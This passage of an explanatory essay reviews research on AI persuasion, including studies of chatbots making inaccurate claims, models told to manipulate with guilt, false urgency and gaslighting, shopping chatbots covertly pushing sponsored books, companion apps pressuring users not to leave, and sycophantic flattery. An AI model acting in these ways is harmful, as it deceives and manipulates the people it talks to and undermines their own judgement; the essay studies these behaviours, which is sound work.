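| Telling a large Llama model to make up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

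The instruction to supply plenty of facts also made the AI's claims much less accurate. With that prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. In the set-ups that should have been most persuasive, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, which is six or seven inaccurate claims. Across the whole study, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16%, or about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

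The falsehoods don't seem to have made these chatbots persuasive. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that a larger number of inaccurate claims helped. Telling a model to make things up didn't help either, although that was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The inaccuracies more likely arise because a chatbot has a limited supply of well-established facts on any subject and starts to include doubtful ones when its instructions call for 25 facts in a short conversation.

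If this is right, an operator could make a chatbot more truthful without losing much persuasive power. But an operator who doesn't care about the truth has little reason to do so, unless listeners notice the errors and stop believing the chatbot.

People mostly don't notice inaccurate claims. In their contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between these answers and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, which means that differences in accuracy account for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in suspicion. Errors in the fact-checking would lower the measured correlation, but they are unlikely to hide a strong one. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

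This seems to conflict with a finding that Simon and Altay rely on. Pfänder and Altay pooled studies of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries and found that people are, on average, good at telling false news from true. The findings may differ because people can often recognise a fabricated news story by how shocking it is or how conveniently it suits one side. A wrong figure for the number of empty homes in Leeds, halfway through a sensible argument about housing, has neither of these signs, and few people know the right figure.

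This evidence doesn't show that AI makes public debate less accurate overall. Some of the models in the contest with experts were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Political campaigns misled people long before chatbots existed, so AI's effect on what people believe depends partly on whose arguments it replaces.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

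Simon and Altay see early evidence that language models persuade better when the facts support them. They cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a chatbot greatly reduced people's belief in false conspiracy theories, but not in real conspiracies such as MK Ultra, a covert CIA programme.

In 2026, Costello and colleagues found that AI models can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Hackenburg and colleagues also say that AI can do both.

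The two studies are consistent if the chatbot's behaviour, rather than people's own judgement, protected them in 2024. The chatbot may have argued only weakly against MK Ultra because its training data showed that MK Ultra was real. An operator could remove that protection by changing the chatbot's instructions. Alternatively, participants may have kept believing in MK Ultra because they saw that the case against it was weak, but the same judgement should then have protected them from a chatbot promoting a false theory. The 2026 result makes the first explanation more likely, as does people's failure to notice false claims in the contest with experts.

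Chatbots' default behaviour therefore matters a great deal. Ahmed reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, popular chatbots consistently pushed back against false claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. An ordinary chatbot is probably a good influence on someone who asks about these theories. The danger comes from a chatbot that someone has set up to promote them, which users may not be able to tell apart from an ordinary one.

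### One-sided truths and obvious fakes

Fact-checkers usually look at one claim at a time, so they can miss text that misleads by omission. Suppose a council asks a chatbot to brief its members on whether new tram lines reduce traffic. Of ten good studies, three found that traffic fell and seven found no change. The brief describes the three accurately and leaves out the other seven. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, but a councillor who relies on the brief will wrongly believe that the evidence consistently shows a fall in traffic.

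Misinformation includes misleading content, and whether the brief is misleading depends on what readers take it to be. Leaving out the other side is not enough on its own, or every closing speech by a defence lawyer would be misinformation. A councillor who knows that the tram company wrote the brief will expect it to be one-sided and can ask the bus company for its version, but one who thinks it is a neutral summary has no reason to look further.

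Using selected facts to mislead people is also an old political technique. Simon and Altay give the example of far-right politicians who use true stories about crimes by individual immigrants to support unfounded claims about immigrants in general. Language models can select facts in the same way. The accuracy scores in persuasion experiments would not show this selection, so they probably understate how misleading the conversations were.

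False content may not deceive anyone if it is obviously fake. NPR (2024) describes how the Indonesian party Golkar used AI to make a video of Suharto, the country's former dictator, endorsing its candidates. Suharto died in 2008, so few Indonesians can have believed that he recorded it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* classified half of the AI uses in one collection from the 2024 elections as not deceptive, including parody and satire. Such content may still do harm without changing anyone's beliefs about what happened. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor suggests in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that a fake video of a politician behaving badly can leave viewers with negative feelings about the politician even when they know it is fake. If so, labelling fakes would not fully solve the problem.

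Several of the Talarico adverts fall somewhere in between. The Express Tribune (2026) describes one in which a lifelike AI version of Talarico recites social media posts he wrote years earlier, with the words "AI-generated" in small, faint type in a corner. The quotations were real, but the advert invented his tone of voice and facial expressions, which affect how viewers judge a speaker. PolitiFact examined another group's adverts, which put a realistic Talarico into mocking scenes that never took place.

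Such adverts can mislead viewers even if their makers call them satire. If a million people see an advert and 95% of them realise that the scene is invented, 50,000 people still think it happened. The Knight analysis sorted its cases by whether someone intended to deceive, but to find out whether an advert misinforms people, researchers would have to ask those who saw it.

### Losing trust without being deceived

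AI fakes can also do harm when nobody believes them, by making people doubt things that are real. When fakes are common enough, a dishonest person can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily told Axios that he worries about this more than about people falling for AI-generated content.

People sometimes dismiss real photographs as fake. In 2024, a claim spread online that photographs of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were fake because the side of her plane did not reflect the crowd. The crowd was real, and the plane was at the wrong angle to reflect it (Atlantic Council, 2024).

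Even careful people have reason to trust videos less once fakes become easy to make. Suppose voters think there is a 10% chance that their mayor takes bribes, and then a video appears of her taking one. If half of all corrupt mayors end up in such a video, but only 1 in 200 honest mayors do, the video is 100 times more likely to appear if she is corrupt. This changes the odds of corruption from 1:9 to 100:9, or about 92%. If fakes become so easy to make that 1 in 10 honest mayors end up in one, the video is only 5 times more likely to appear if she is corrupt, and the odds become 5:9, or about 36%. The voters have reasoned well both times, but in the second case a corrupt mayor has a good chance of staying in office despite a genuine video.

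Simon and Altay accept that the liar's dividend is real, citing limited evidence that it can work for politicians, but they doubt that AI adds much to it. Politicians have always denied embarrassing evidence, and their supporters have often believed them. Years before ChatGPT existed, for example, Donald Trump questioned whether the "Access Hollywood" tape was authentic. On this view, people's existing trust in the person denying the evidence matters most.

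Trust in whoever publishes the evidence also matters. If a newspaper has traced the video of the mayor to the person who filmed it, voters can mostly rule out a fake, and the video regains most of its value as evidence. Chatbots are a poor substitute for such checking. In the Brennan Center's tests, most of them could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

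As fakes improve, people will depend more on newspapers, courts and election officials to tell them what is real. But Simon warns that these institutions could lose the public's trust if they use AI carelessly, even if they mean well. In many countries, people already dislike the use of AI by governments, parties and the news media, and expect it to make these institutions worse. They might stop believing that elections are fair because they think politicians are using AI to meddle in them, even if this rarely happens.

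Some loss of trust would be deserved. If a newspaper starts publishing AI-written articles full of mistakes, its readers should trust it less. The harm that Simon describes is greatest when people lose trust in institutions still doing their job well. Election officials seem to share this concern. In survey results that Bode and Groome describe, their main worries about AI included inaccurate content and the loss of public trust in elections.

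There is little direct evidence that AI fakes have made people more distrustful in general. Simon and Altay cite one small German experiment in which seeing deepfakes made people rate all kinds of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them the content was fake. Simon and Altay think people may respond by relying more on sources they already trust, which would help good newspapers. But they might also stop trying to work out what is true. One observer told NPR that in 2024 the "general polluting of the information ecosystem" had led people to give up.

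Warnings about AI could make this worse. According to a March 2026 poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Pfänder and Altay found that people are already too sceptical of true news, and Simon, Altay and Mercier warn that alarming messages about AI can reduce trust in accurate reporting. A warning is useful only if it helps people tell true news from false. If 5 of every 100 news items are false, and a warning instead makes someone reject an extra tenth of everything she reads, she will reject 19 more true items for each additional false one.

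## Manipulation: influence that goes around a person's judgement

More accurate chatbots could still manipulate people, because guilt and flattery can work without false statements. The manipulation account is hard to apply, though, because philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is.

### Four definitions and their problems

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which works in ways the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. This definition fits subliminal messages, and paid advice that looks impartial. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, and people commonly call them manipulation. The pressure is also obvious when a companion chatbot answers "goodnight" by begging its user to stay.

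Another definition, that manipulation bypasses reason as hypnosis supposedly does, would cover very little. A guilt trip works only on someone who can think about what she owes other people, and deception often relies on the victim reasoning well. For example, a tram company's chatbot might pose as a neighbour with no stake in the new line. A resident believes what it tells her about the route because she infers that such a neighbour has no motive to mislead her. The company manipulates her by relying on that sensible inference.

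Perhaps manipulation instead exploits a weakness, such as loneliness or a known bias. Some evidence suggests patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says 90% of patients survive it than if she says 10% die. But she has to describe the odds somehow, so on a strict reading of this definition she can't avoid manipulating them. One reply is that only deliberate exploitation counts. The encyclopedia compares this to a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other but still shouldn't deliberately bump a rival out of the door.

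Even with that repair, the definition misses a case from *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023). Anna is arguing with Bob about abortion, and everything she tells him is true and relevant. But she deliberately leaves out some facts about fetal development that Bob would count against her view, because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. Bob shows no weakness, since he draws a reasonable conclusion from what he has heard.

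The last definition comes from the philosopher Michael Klenk, who has described online manipulation as "sometimes hidden, always careless". He means that the manipulator wants an effect and doesn't care whether the other person gets good reasons. This definition suits AI well because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, for example, the reward model scored each draft reply only by how much it was likely to change the listener's view. But the definition implies that the chatbot was manipulating people even when the top-scoring draft was the best argument. It also implies that Anna isn't manipulating Bob, since she cares a great deal about him having what she regards as the right reasons.

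Some philosophers conclude that manipulation has no single definition. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that even the most influential account fails. That account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks is unwarranted. The broad definition, that manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, covers most of these cases but has a vague boundary.

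### Why a true conclusion is no excuse

Even if Anna is right about abortion, Breakey thinks she has wronged Bob, because he would want to decide on all the evidence he considers relevant, and she has secretly narrowed it. Her strategy also fails Breakey's "sunlight test", since it would stop working if Bob knew about it. Breakey makes exceptions for salespeople and politicians, whom everyone expects to argue one side, and for a speaker who has only a few minutes and uses them to make her strongest points.

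*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) draws a similar distinction. It holds that manipulation always causes "process harm", because it undermines a person's ability to decide for herself, but causes "outcome harm" only if it works and leaves her worse off.

People who care only about true beliefs also have a reason to object to manipulation. If a chatbot shames a man into having a vaccine, another chatbot can use the same tactic to dissuade him from having the next one. He would be harder to dissuade if he had understood the evidence.

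Manipulation is not always wrong, since the vaccine may save the man's life. Strong emotion is not proof of manipulation either. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) gives the example of a film that shows conditions on factory farms with hardly any narration. A viewer who is horrified and changes her mind may be responding to good moral reasons, even though nobody has stated them.

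### How often AI manipulates, and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro model. Depending on the experiment, participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two fictitious health supplements.

About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked with Gemini, which had a covert goal of moving them in a particular direction. Its system prompt either instructed it to use manipulative techniques or prohibited it from deceiving people or making things up.

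This is the share of people who changed sides, among those who initially disagreed with what the cards or the model argued for:

| Subject | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. In the finance experiments, 327 people changed sides after talking to the manipulative version and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87 to 1. With the cards, 153 changed sides and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.4. The manipulative version's odds ratios were 2.1 on public policy and 1.4 on health. For the version told not to deceive, they were 3.1 on finance, 1.8 on public policy and 0.8 on health, though the 0.8 could be due to chance.

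Some people also acted on their new opinions. After talking to the manipulative version, 62% invested a real bonus in their chosen funds, compared with 52% of those given the cards, and 40% signed a petition, compared with 34%. Neither version had a detectable effect on donations to a campaign group or on spending on supplements. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from British and American volunteers may not hold elsewhere.

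The researchers separately had an AI judge search the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt, exaggerated fears, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model told not to deceive. In conversations with simulated users, the rate was 22.3% for a model with a covert goal and no instruction to manipulate, and 1.9% for a model told only to help the user decide. Giving a model a side to argue for therefore seems enough to produce some manipulation.

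Using manipulative techniques more often did not reliably persuade more people. On public policy, the model told to manipulate used these techniques in over three times as many replies as the other version, but the two did not differ detectably in how many people they persuaded. On health, the manipulative version did clearly better. That may be because the other version was unusually poor on that subject. Participants rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5, compared with more than 4 in the other subjects, and the model's safety training on medical topics may have made it stiff and repetitive.

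People tended to change their opinions less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked other groups or tried to make them distrust those around them. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

Both versions concealed their goal, so anyone who thinks hidden intent is enough for manipulation would say that both manipulated everyone they talked to. Because no version argued openly for its side, the experiments don't show how much the concealment itself contributed.

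### Selling books

A shopping experiment provides more evidence about concealment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one from a large catalogue. They had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", without telling the readers. Some readers used an ordinary search engine, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

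| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

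(The detection score is the average share of the books a reader named as promoted that really were. Readers who noticed no promotion scored zero.)

Switching from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference to sales unless the chatbot had instructions to persuade. Sales were about 20 points lower when it hid the persuasion than when it persuaded openly, because it had to tone down its sales talk. But it still sold far more than the search engine did, and hardly anyone could tell what it was promoting.

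The warning and labels made little difference, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be chance. This makes it harder to define manipulation as hidden influence. The chatbot used nearly the same tactics and had about the same effect with and without the labels, but its influence was hidden only without them.

The tactics most strongly linked to success were warning readers about the other books and describing those books briefly and flatly. Invented claims were rare, so a shop could substantially influence its customers' choices without telling them much that was false.

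Salvi and colleagues also offered readers a dollar in place of their book. About a third kept the book, whether or not a chatbot had pushed it, which they take as a sign of real conviction. However, the sponsored books were chosen at random from those that matched each request, so they were probably as good as the rest. The result might be different if a seller used a chatbot to push worse books. When readers learned what had happened, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had met a persuasive chatbot.

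### Companion chatbots

The companies behind companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, usually earn more when people keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what happens when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, chatting briefly with six popular apps and then saying goodbye, 200 times for each app.

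Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure in 37.4% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. They told users it was too soon to go, claimed to need them, or hinted at something they would miss. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so it is possible to build a companion app that doesn't pressure users to stay.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults who had just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot. People who received a plain goodbye sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 and stayed for 98 seconds. When the chatbot claimed to exist only for the user, people stayed for 42 seconds.

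Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, while anger led people to send more messages in every group that faced pressure. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it, as if they might hurt the chatbot's feelings.

A minute and a half is a small loss, and the experiment used strangers in a single session. The effect could be larger for someone who talks to the same companion every night, or smaller once she has learned to ignore the tactics. De Freitas and colleagues also found that the tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, which gives companies some reason to avoid them.

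### Flattery

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with its users too readily or praises them too much. The best evidence on everyday decisions suggests that sycophancy does not make people more extreme, though many researchers fear it does. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot.

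The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who made the same decisions without AI. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot had a smaller effect, but it still did not move people further apart than those without AI. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82.3% had expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart.

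Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the information that comes with it. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together in their views than those who used it less.

Flattery may do more harm in people's personal lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. The difference was small, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. An earlier study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that sycophantic advice made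 people less willing to repair a conflict but more trusting of the chatbot.

People may like some flattery from a chatbot but tire of more. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, and 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one to a neutral one and one that challenged them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, but they were comparing it with an ordinary chatbot that already flattered them.

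These averages could hide serious harm to a few people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that in the conversations it examined, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. Those conversations came from people who had been drawn into delusions, so they can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. It is also unclear whether chatbots make people lonelier. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the type of chatbot use people were assigned had no significant effect on loneliness. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, but that may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

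### Is it irrational to be persuaded by an AI?

Most of the persuasion in the large experiments came from facts and arguments, which are harder to criticise than guilt and flattery. McKenna considers whether there is something wrong with being persuaded by an AI even in this way. According to what McKenna calls the Rationality Argument, opinions formed this way are irrational, or at least less rational than they would otherwise be.

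McKenna thinks the simple version is clearly mistaken. Suppose someone hears a chatbot's good arguments for lower taxes on the rich, thinks them over and becomes less confident that these taxes should rise. She has changed her mind rationally in response to new evidence.

A better version of the argument focuses on trust. Few people can check a claim about taxes and growth themselves, so they have to judge whether to trust whoever makes it. McKenna replies that people also lie and make mistakes, and that we have no general reason to trust AI less than we trust them.

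The weakest claim is that an opinion formed with AI is less rational than one formed in some other way. McKenna asks what the alternative would be. Hardly anyone can work out tax policy alone. A well-informed and honest friend would be a better source than a chatbot, but such friends are rare, and an ill-informed one would be worse.

I find no fault with the reply to the simple version.

The reply about trust is weaker, because it compares AI in general with people in general and sets aside operators who act in bad faith. A listener needs to know about the particular chatbot she is talking to, including who wrote its instructions. Since people are bad at noticing false claims, she can respond rationally to what she hears and still struggle to judge how much to trust it.

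### Thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour

At full speed, the AI that competed with expert persuaders made 37 factual claims, about one every 23 seconds, including the time the person spent typing. If each claim took two minutes to check, checking them all would take about an hour and a quarter. If every claim is true, is this rational persuasion or manipulation?

There is a good case for calling it rational persuasion. The chatbot offers reasons, and if the listener changes her mind because she recognises some of them, the exchange meets the conditions Mitchell and Douglas set out, as long as whoever deployed the chatbot intended this. She can scroll back, ask questions or look things up afterwards. Lecturers and textbooks also make claims faster than anyone can check them, and students aren't expected to believe only what they have verified.

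Speed is also a poor test for manipulation. Even the slowed-down AI made more claims than anyone could check in the time available. A good deal of ordinary teaching does the same, so by that standard it would also count as manipulation.

The argument for calling it manipulation starts with the possibility that the sheer number of claims impresses the listener. Relying on the number is sensible if the evidence is a fair sample, but a persuader's evidence isn't.

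Suppose that 60% of the relevant facts favour a policy if it is good, and only 40% if it is bad. All the facts matter equally, and the listener starts out thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely. If she hears ten facts picked at random and all ten favour the policy, the odds that it is good become

(0.6 ÷ 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1.

If the chatbot picked ten favourable facts on purpose, it could have found them whether or not the claim was true, so the odds should stay at 1 to 1. A listener who mistakes them for a fair sample will be about 98% sure of a claim she has no more reason to believe than before. Real facts differ in importance, so even a one-sided selection can teach her something, but she should give much less weight to the number of facts.

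Breakey's exception for speakers who are short of time doesn't do much to excuse the chatbot either. Someone with two minutes can reasonably leave out the other side, but the chatbot left out the strongest objection even though it had room for 37 claims.

As with the one-sided brief on tram lines, the answer depends less on speed than on whether the listener knows she is hearing only one side. If she takes the chatbot for a neutral adviser, it is manipulating her even though everything it tells her is true. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the experiments come closer to rational persuasion than a covert version would.

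However, people who know about an influence may still not adjust for it. In the bookshop experiment, most readers still chose a sponsored book when the labels were in plain view. Researchers could test this for political arguments by telling some participants that the chatbot has left out the other side's evidence. If those participants were persuaded as much as the rest, either the persuasion didn't depend on concealment or they had failed to allow for what they knew. Asking them what the other side would say might help distinguish between these explanations.

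### Measuring something that experts can't define

Counting manipulation may seem pointless if experts can't agree on where it begins, and Akbulut and colleagues' own checks give this objection some support. Their AI judge matched expert labels on 95% of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult cases, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the AI judge and −0.05 with ordinary raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

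Disagreement about hard cases doesn't make the easy ones unclear, though. People disagree about exactly when someone becomes bald, but they can still tell whether a treatment regrows hair. The difficult set also contained only replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it left out the obvious negatives, which are easiest to agree on.

A comparison can also remain valid when errors make a single figure unreliable. Suppose the AI judge catches 94% of manipulative replies but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The measured rates of 30.3% and 8.8% would then correspond to true rates of about 28% and 4%. The lower rate falls by about half, but this strengthens the finding that instructions to manipulate increase manipulation. The calculation assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both groups.

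Researchers can avoid some of the dispute by measuring narrower things that don't require a theory of manipulation. Two people who read the companion apps' replies to a goodbye agreed almost perfectly on which replies applied emotional pressure. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), users rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference.

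A list of narrow measures can still leave out the tactics that matter most. The eight techniques in the DeepMind study don't include the bookshop chatbots' most successful tactics, which were casting doubt on the alternatives and describing them dully. They also don't include leaving out the other side's best evidence. A chatbot could score zero on all eight and still manipulate people the way Anna manipulates Bob.

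## Personalisation: a different message for each person

The chatbots in most of the experiments described so far knew little or nothing about the people they were persuading. On the personalisation account, AI becomes much more dangerous once it knows whom it is talking to:

1. AI can work out people's personalities, politics and worries from the data they leave behind.
2. It can write a different message for every person at almost no cost.
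3. A message written for one person persuades her much better than the best message written for everybody.
4. So anyone with enough data and a good model can persuade people far more effectively than before.

AI can already infer people's traits and write messages to suit them. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) note in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that algorithms could estimate personality from Facebook likes, card spending and smartphone data before chatbots were common. In the days of Cambridge Analytica, campaigns lacked a cheap way to write thousands of versions of a message, which language models now provide. Researchers disagree about whether those versions persuade people much better than a single good message.

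### Targeting, tailoring and adapting

The word "personalisation" covers three different things, and studies that seem to contradict each other have often tested different ones.

Targeting means choosing who receives a message, without necessarily changing the message. A tram campaign might send its leaflet about parking only to people who own cars. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* mentions a Dutch foundation, hired by more than 70 political parties, that combined polls with municipal data to work out where their supporters lived.

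Tailoring means changing the content to suit the recipient, so that a nurse and a shopkeeper get different letters about the same tram.

Adapting means responding to what someone says during a conversation. If a resident tells the campaign's chatbot that she is worried about noise, it can talk about noise, even if it started with no information about her.

Ordinary chatbots adapt to everyone they talk to. So when researchers compare a chatbot that has personal data with one that doesn't, they measure only what the data add to this adaptation. The data may not add much, since someone who cares about noise, for example, will probably mention it anyway.

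### What the experiments tested

The early studies used models that are long out of date. Matz and colleagues had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone adverts for opposite personalities, such as an enthusiastic extravert and somebody reserved and quiet. People then rated which advert in each pair was more effective.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran 600 short online debates with 900 people. Each person argued for a randomly chosen side, against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

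In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues tested targeting by using data about people to choose which ready-made political advert each person saw. MIT News reported that using one characteristic to choose the advert worked as well as using several.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested tailoring on 8,587 Americans. Most of them read a 200-word message that GPT-4 had just written about one of four political issues. Some messages drew on one to nine true facts about the reader, some on false facts, and some on no personal information.

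In the largest test, part of the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising a conversation. They told the chatbot how the person had rated the issue and why, fine-tuned models on conversations that included this information, or gave it to the reward model that chose between draft replies. The fine-tuning and the reward model also used nine other details, such as age, party and trust in AI.

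| Study | Personalised version | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Advert for the reader's personality | Advert for the opposite personality | People tended to prefer the matching advert on three traits out of four |
| Salvi and colleagues | Debate against GPT-4 with six facts about the person | Debate against GPT-4 without them | Odds of greater agreement with GPT-4 about 49% higher |
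| Tappin and colleagues | Advert chosen for each person | Campaigning without such targeting | An advantage that varied a lot between issues |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Message using true facts | Message using no facts | 4.8 points against 6.2 (could be chance) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation using personal data | Conversation without it | 0.4 points more persuasive |

The 49% differs from Salvi and colleagues' best-known figure, 81%, which compares GPT-4 with personal data to human debaters without any. GPT-4 without the data also had 22% higher odds than those humans, so the data themselves multiplied the odds by 1.81 ÷ 1.22, or about 1.49. Each group had only 150 debates, and the 49% result narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance (P = 0.04), so the true effect could easily be much smaller. Human debaters who received the same six facts did no better than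 those who didn't.

### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is that the studies made different comparisons. Matz and colleagues' participants chose between an advert meant for people like them and one meant for their opposites. Comparing only matched and mismatched messages can be misleading, as Hackenburg and Margetts' results on support for NATO show. The message written for nobody in particular moved people by 8.4 points, compared with 5.6 for messages based on true information about them and 1.0 for messages based on false information. Without the untargeted message, the gap between 5.6 and 1.0 would look like strong evidence for tailoring.

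People can also prefer an advert without changing their minds. Here too, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, measured how persuasive people thought the adverts were, and found that political adverts matched to personality scored slightly higher. Matz and colleagues also used other measures in their later studies, including how much people would pay.

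Teeny and Matz explained Hackenburg and Margetts' result differently, saying it was to be expected because the messages relied on simple demographic facts rather than psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answer that characteristics such as party, race and age strongly shape political views, and that these are the data real campaigns have. The later *Science* study makes Teeny and Matz's objection less convincing. Its chatbot had each person's view on the issue and their reasons for it, which ought to be more useful than age or personality, yet no method of personalising added more than one point.

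Tailoring can add little even when it works exactly as intended. Suppose a campaign has two messages and an audience made up of two equal groups:

| | Effect on drivers (points) | Effect on cyclists (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Message about traffic | 10 | 6 |
| Message about clean air | 6 | 8 |

If everyone gets the message about traffic, the average effect is 8 points. If each group gets the message that suits it, the average rises to 9. But real data contain mistakes. If the campaign identifies people correctly with probability p, the average effect is

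½ × (10p + 6(1 − p)) + ½ × (8p + 6(1 − p)) = 6 + 3p.

Tailoring gains a quarter of a point at 75% accuracy and nothing at 67%. Below that, the campaign would do better to send everyone the message about traffic. The gain also shrinks if the two groups react alike, and Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that political messages mostly move different groups by similar amounts.

Another reason they offer is that language models may stereotype. Democrats disagree with one another on many issues, so a message aimed at the typical Democrat could put off many others. Knowing more about the reader didn't clearly help either. Each extra fact added 0.13 points, which could be due to chance.

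One possible reason personal data seemed to help GPT-4 in the debates is that the researchers allowed it only one or two sentences per turn. With so little room, it matters a lot which argument comes first. A chatbot with nine minutes and no word limit can make a dozen arguments and will probably include the right one even without personal data. Nobody has tested this by varying both message length and access to personal data in the same experiment.

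*Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, a review of the field, says that early experiments cast doubt on AI microtargeting and that newer ones support it more strongly. But the largest experiment, one of the newer ones, found a gain of 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Argyle and colleagues also found that customised messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Tailoring probably helps a little. The average effect in the *Science* study was 9.4 points, so personalising a million conversations would have about the same effect as holding another 46,000 ordinary ones. A campaign that already had the data would probably personalise its messages, but doing so wouldn't make it much more powerful.

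Targeting may well be worth more than personalising the message. In the petition experiments, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, so a campaign that could find those people would get far more signatures from the same number of conversations.

### Assistants that remember their users

A chatbot could learn far more about someone from a year of their conversations than from a few demographic facts. Those conversations might cover their debts, health and marriage. ChatGPT and Gemini can both draw on earlier chats.

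Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied the effects of personalisation over five days. Their 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. For some, the chatbot had summaries of their previous conversations. For others, it had a profile based on a long survey about their personality, hobbies and life events. For the rest, it had no information about them.

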